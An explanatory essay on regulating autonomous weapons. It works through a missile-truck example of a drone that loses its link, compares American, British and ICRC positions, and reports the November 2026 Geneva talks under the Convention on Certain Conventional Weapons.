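A clearer test is a truck carrying missiles, which is a lawful target. Suppose a commander sends a drone without a radio to search one square kilometre of a town for such trucks for ten minutes. If people are living normally in the town, the drone fails both sides' standards. The limits on area and time don't keep civilians away from the truck, and the commander can't know who will be beside it in eight minutes.

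The two sides disagree about attacks in a town that most people have left. The first side could approve an attack if recent surveillance showed empty streets, but evacuated towns are rarely empty. If 200 residents remain in a town of four square kilometres and are spread evenly, someone would be within 20 metres of about 6% of strikes. People also gather at wells, shelters and food deliveries, so the risk would be much higher on a few streets. A commander might judge this risk acceptable to destroy a launcher that is about to fire at a ship with hundreds of people aboard, but unacceptable to destroy a supply lorry. The drone can apply that distinction only if someone has made it beforehand.

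The 2023 American directive would allow the drone if senior officials approved it, and British policy might. The ICRC's recommendations would not.

Until 2023, Pentagon policy let a drone that had lost its link to jamming attack only targets an operator had already selected. That rule looks like a good compromise for towns, because a person judges each target, though some seconds before impact. It would also be easier to write into an order than "meaningful human control". It has a serious drawback far behind the front, where a target may be out of reach of any reliable link and an army would have to let it go.

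### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the treaty for more than a decade, but it has no protocol on them.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible agreement but leaves its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The experts had agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In drafts from 2025, the group's chair added the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase, like the British formula, is compatible with both sides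 of the dispute over links.

The member states met in Geneva from 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

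The states agreed on two more years of work. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference chose "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said a binding instrument was still possible.

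A larger group of 163 states called for negotiations on "an instrument" in a UN General Assembly committee in October. That word can also mean a document without legal force, so some of these states may not want a treaty.

The states that want a treaty think the existing law is too general to ensure human control and leaves gaps in responsibility when a machine selects the wrong target. They also want rules before armies come to depend on these weapons. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminals will get hold of weapons that target people.

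In earlier rounds of talks, the American delegation argued that the law of war already covers every weapon, that greater accuracy can save civilians, and that it is too early for new rules because the technology is still changing. Russia has also called existing law sufficient. Both countries are developing such weapons, which gives them another reason to avoid limits.

Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already prohibits unlawful attacks, but it doesn't settle whether an army must be able to stop a weapon after launch. A treaty could settle that, but only in specific terms. A binding treaty that required only "context-appropriate" control would leave a drone crew with the same uncertainty. Even a voluntary code could specify for designers what a weapon should do when its link fails.

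Because the convention works by consensus, any of its 128 members can block a stronger text. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers therefore want governments to prepare for talks outside it. Governments negotiated the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, and the United States and Russia have joined neither.
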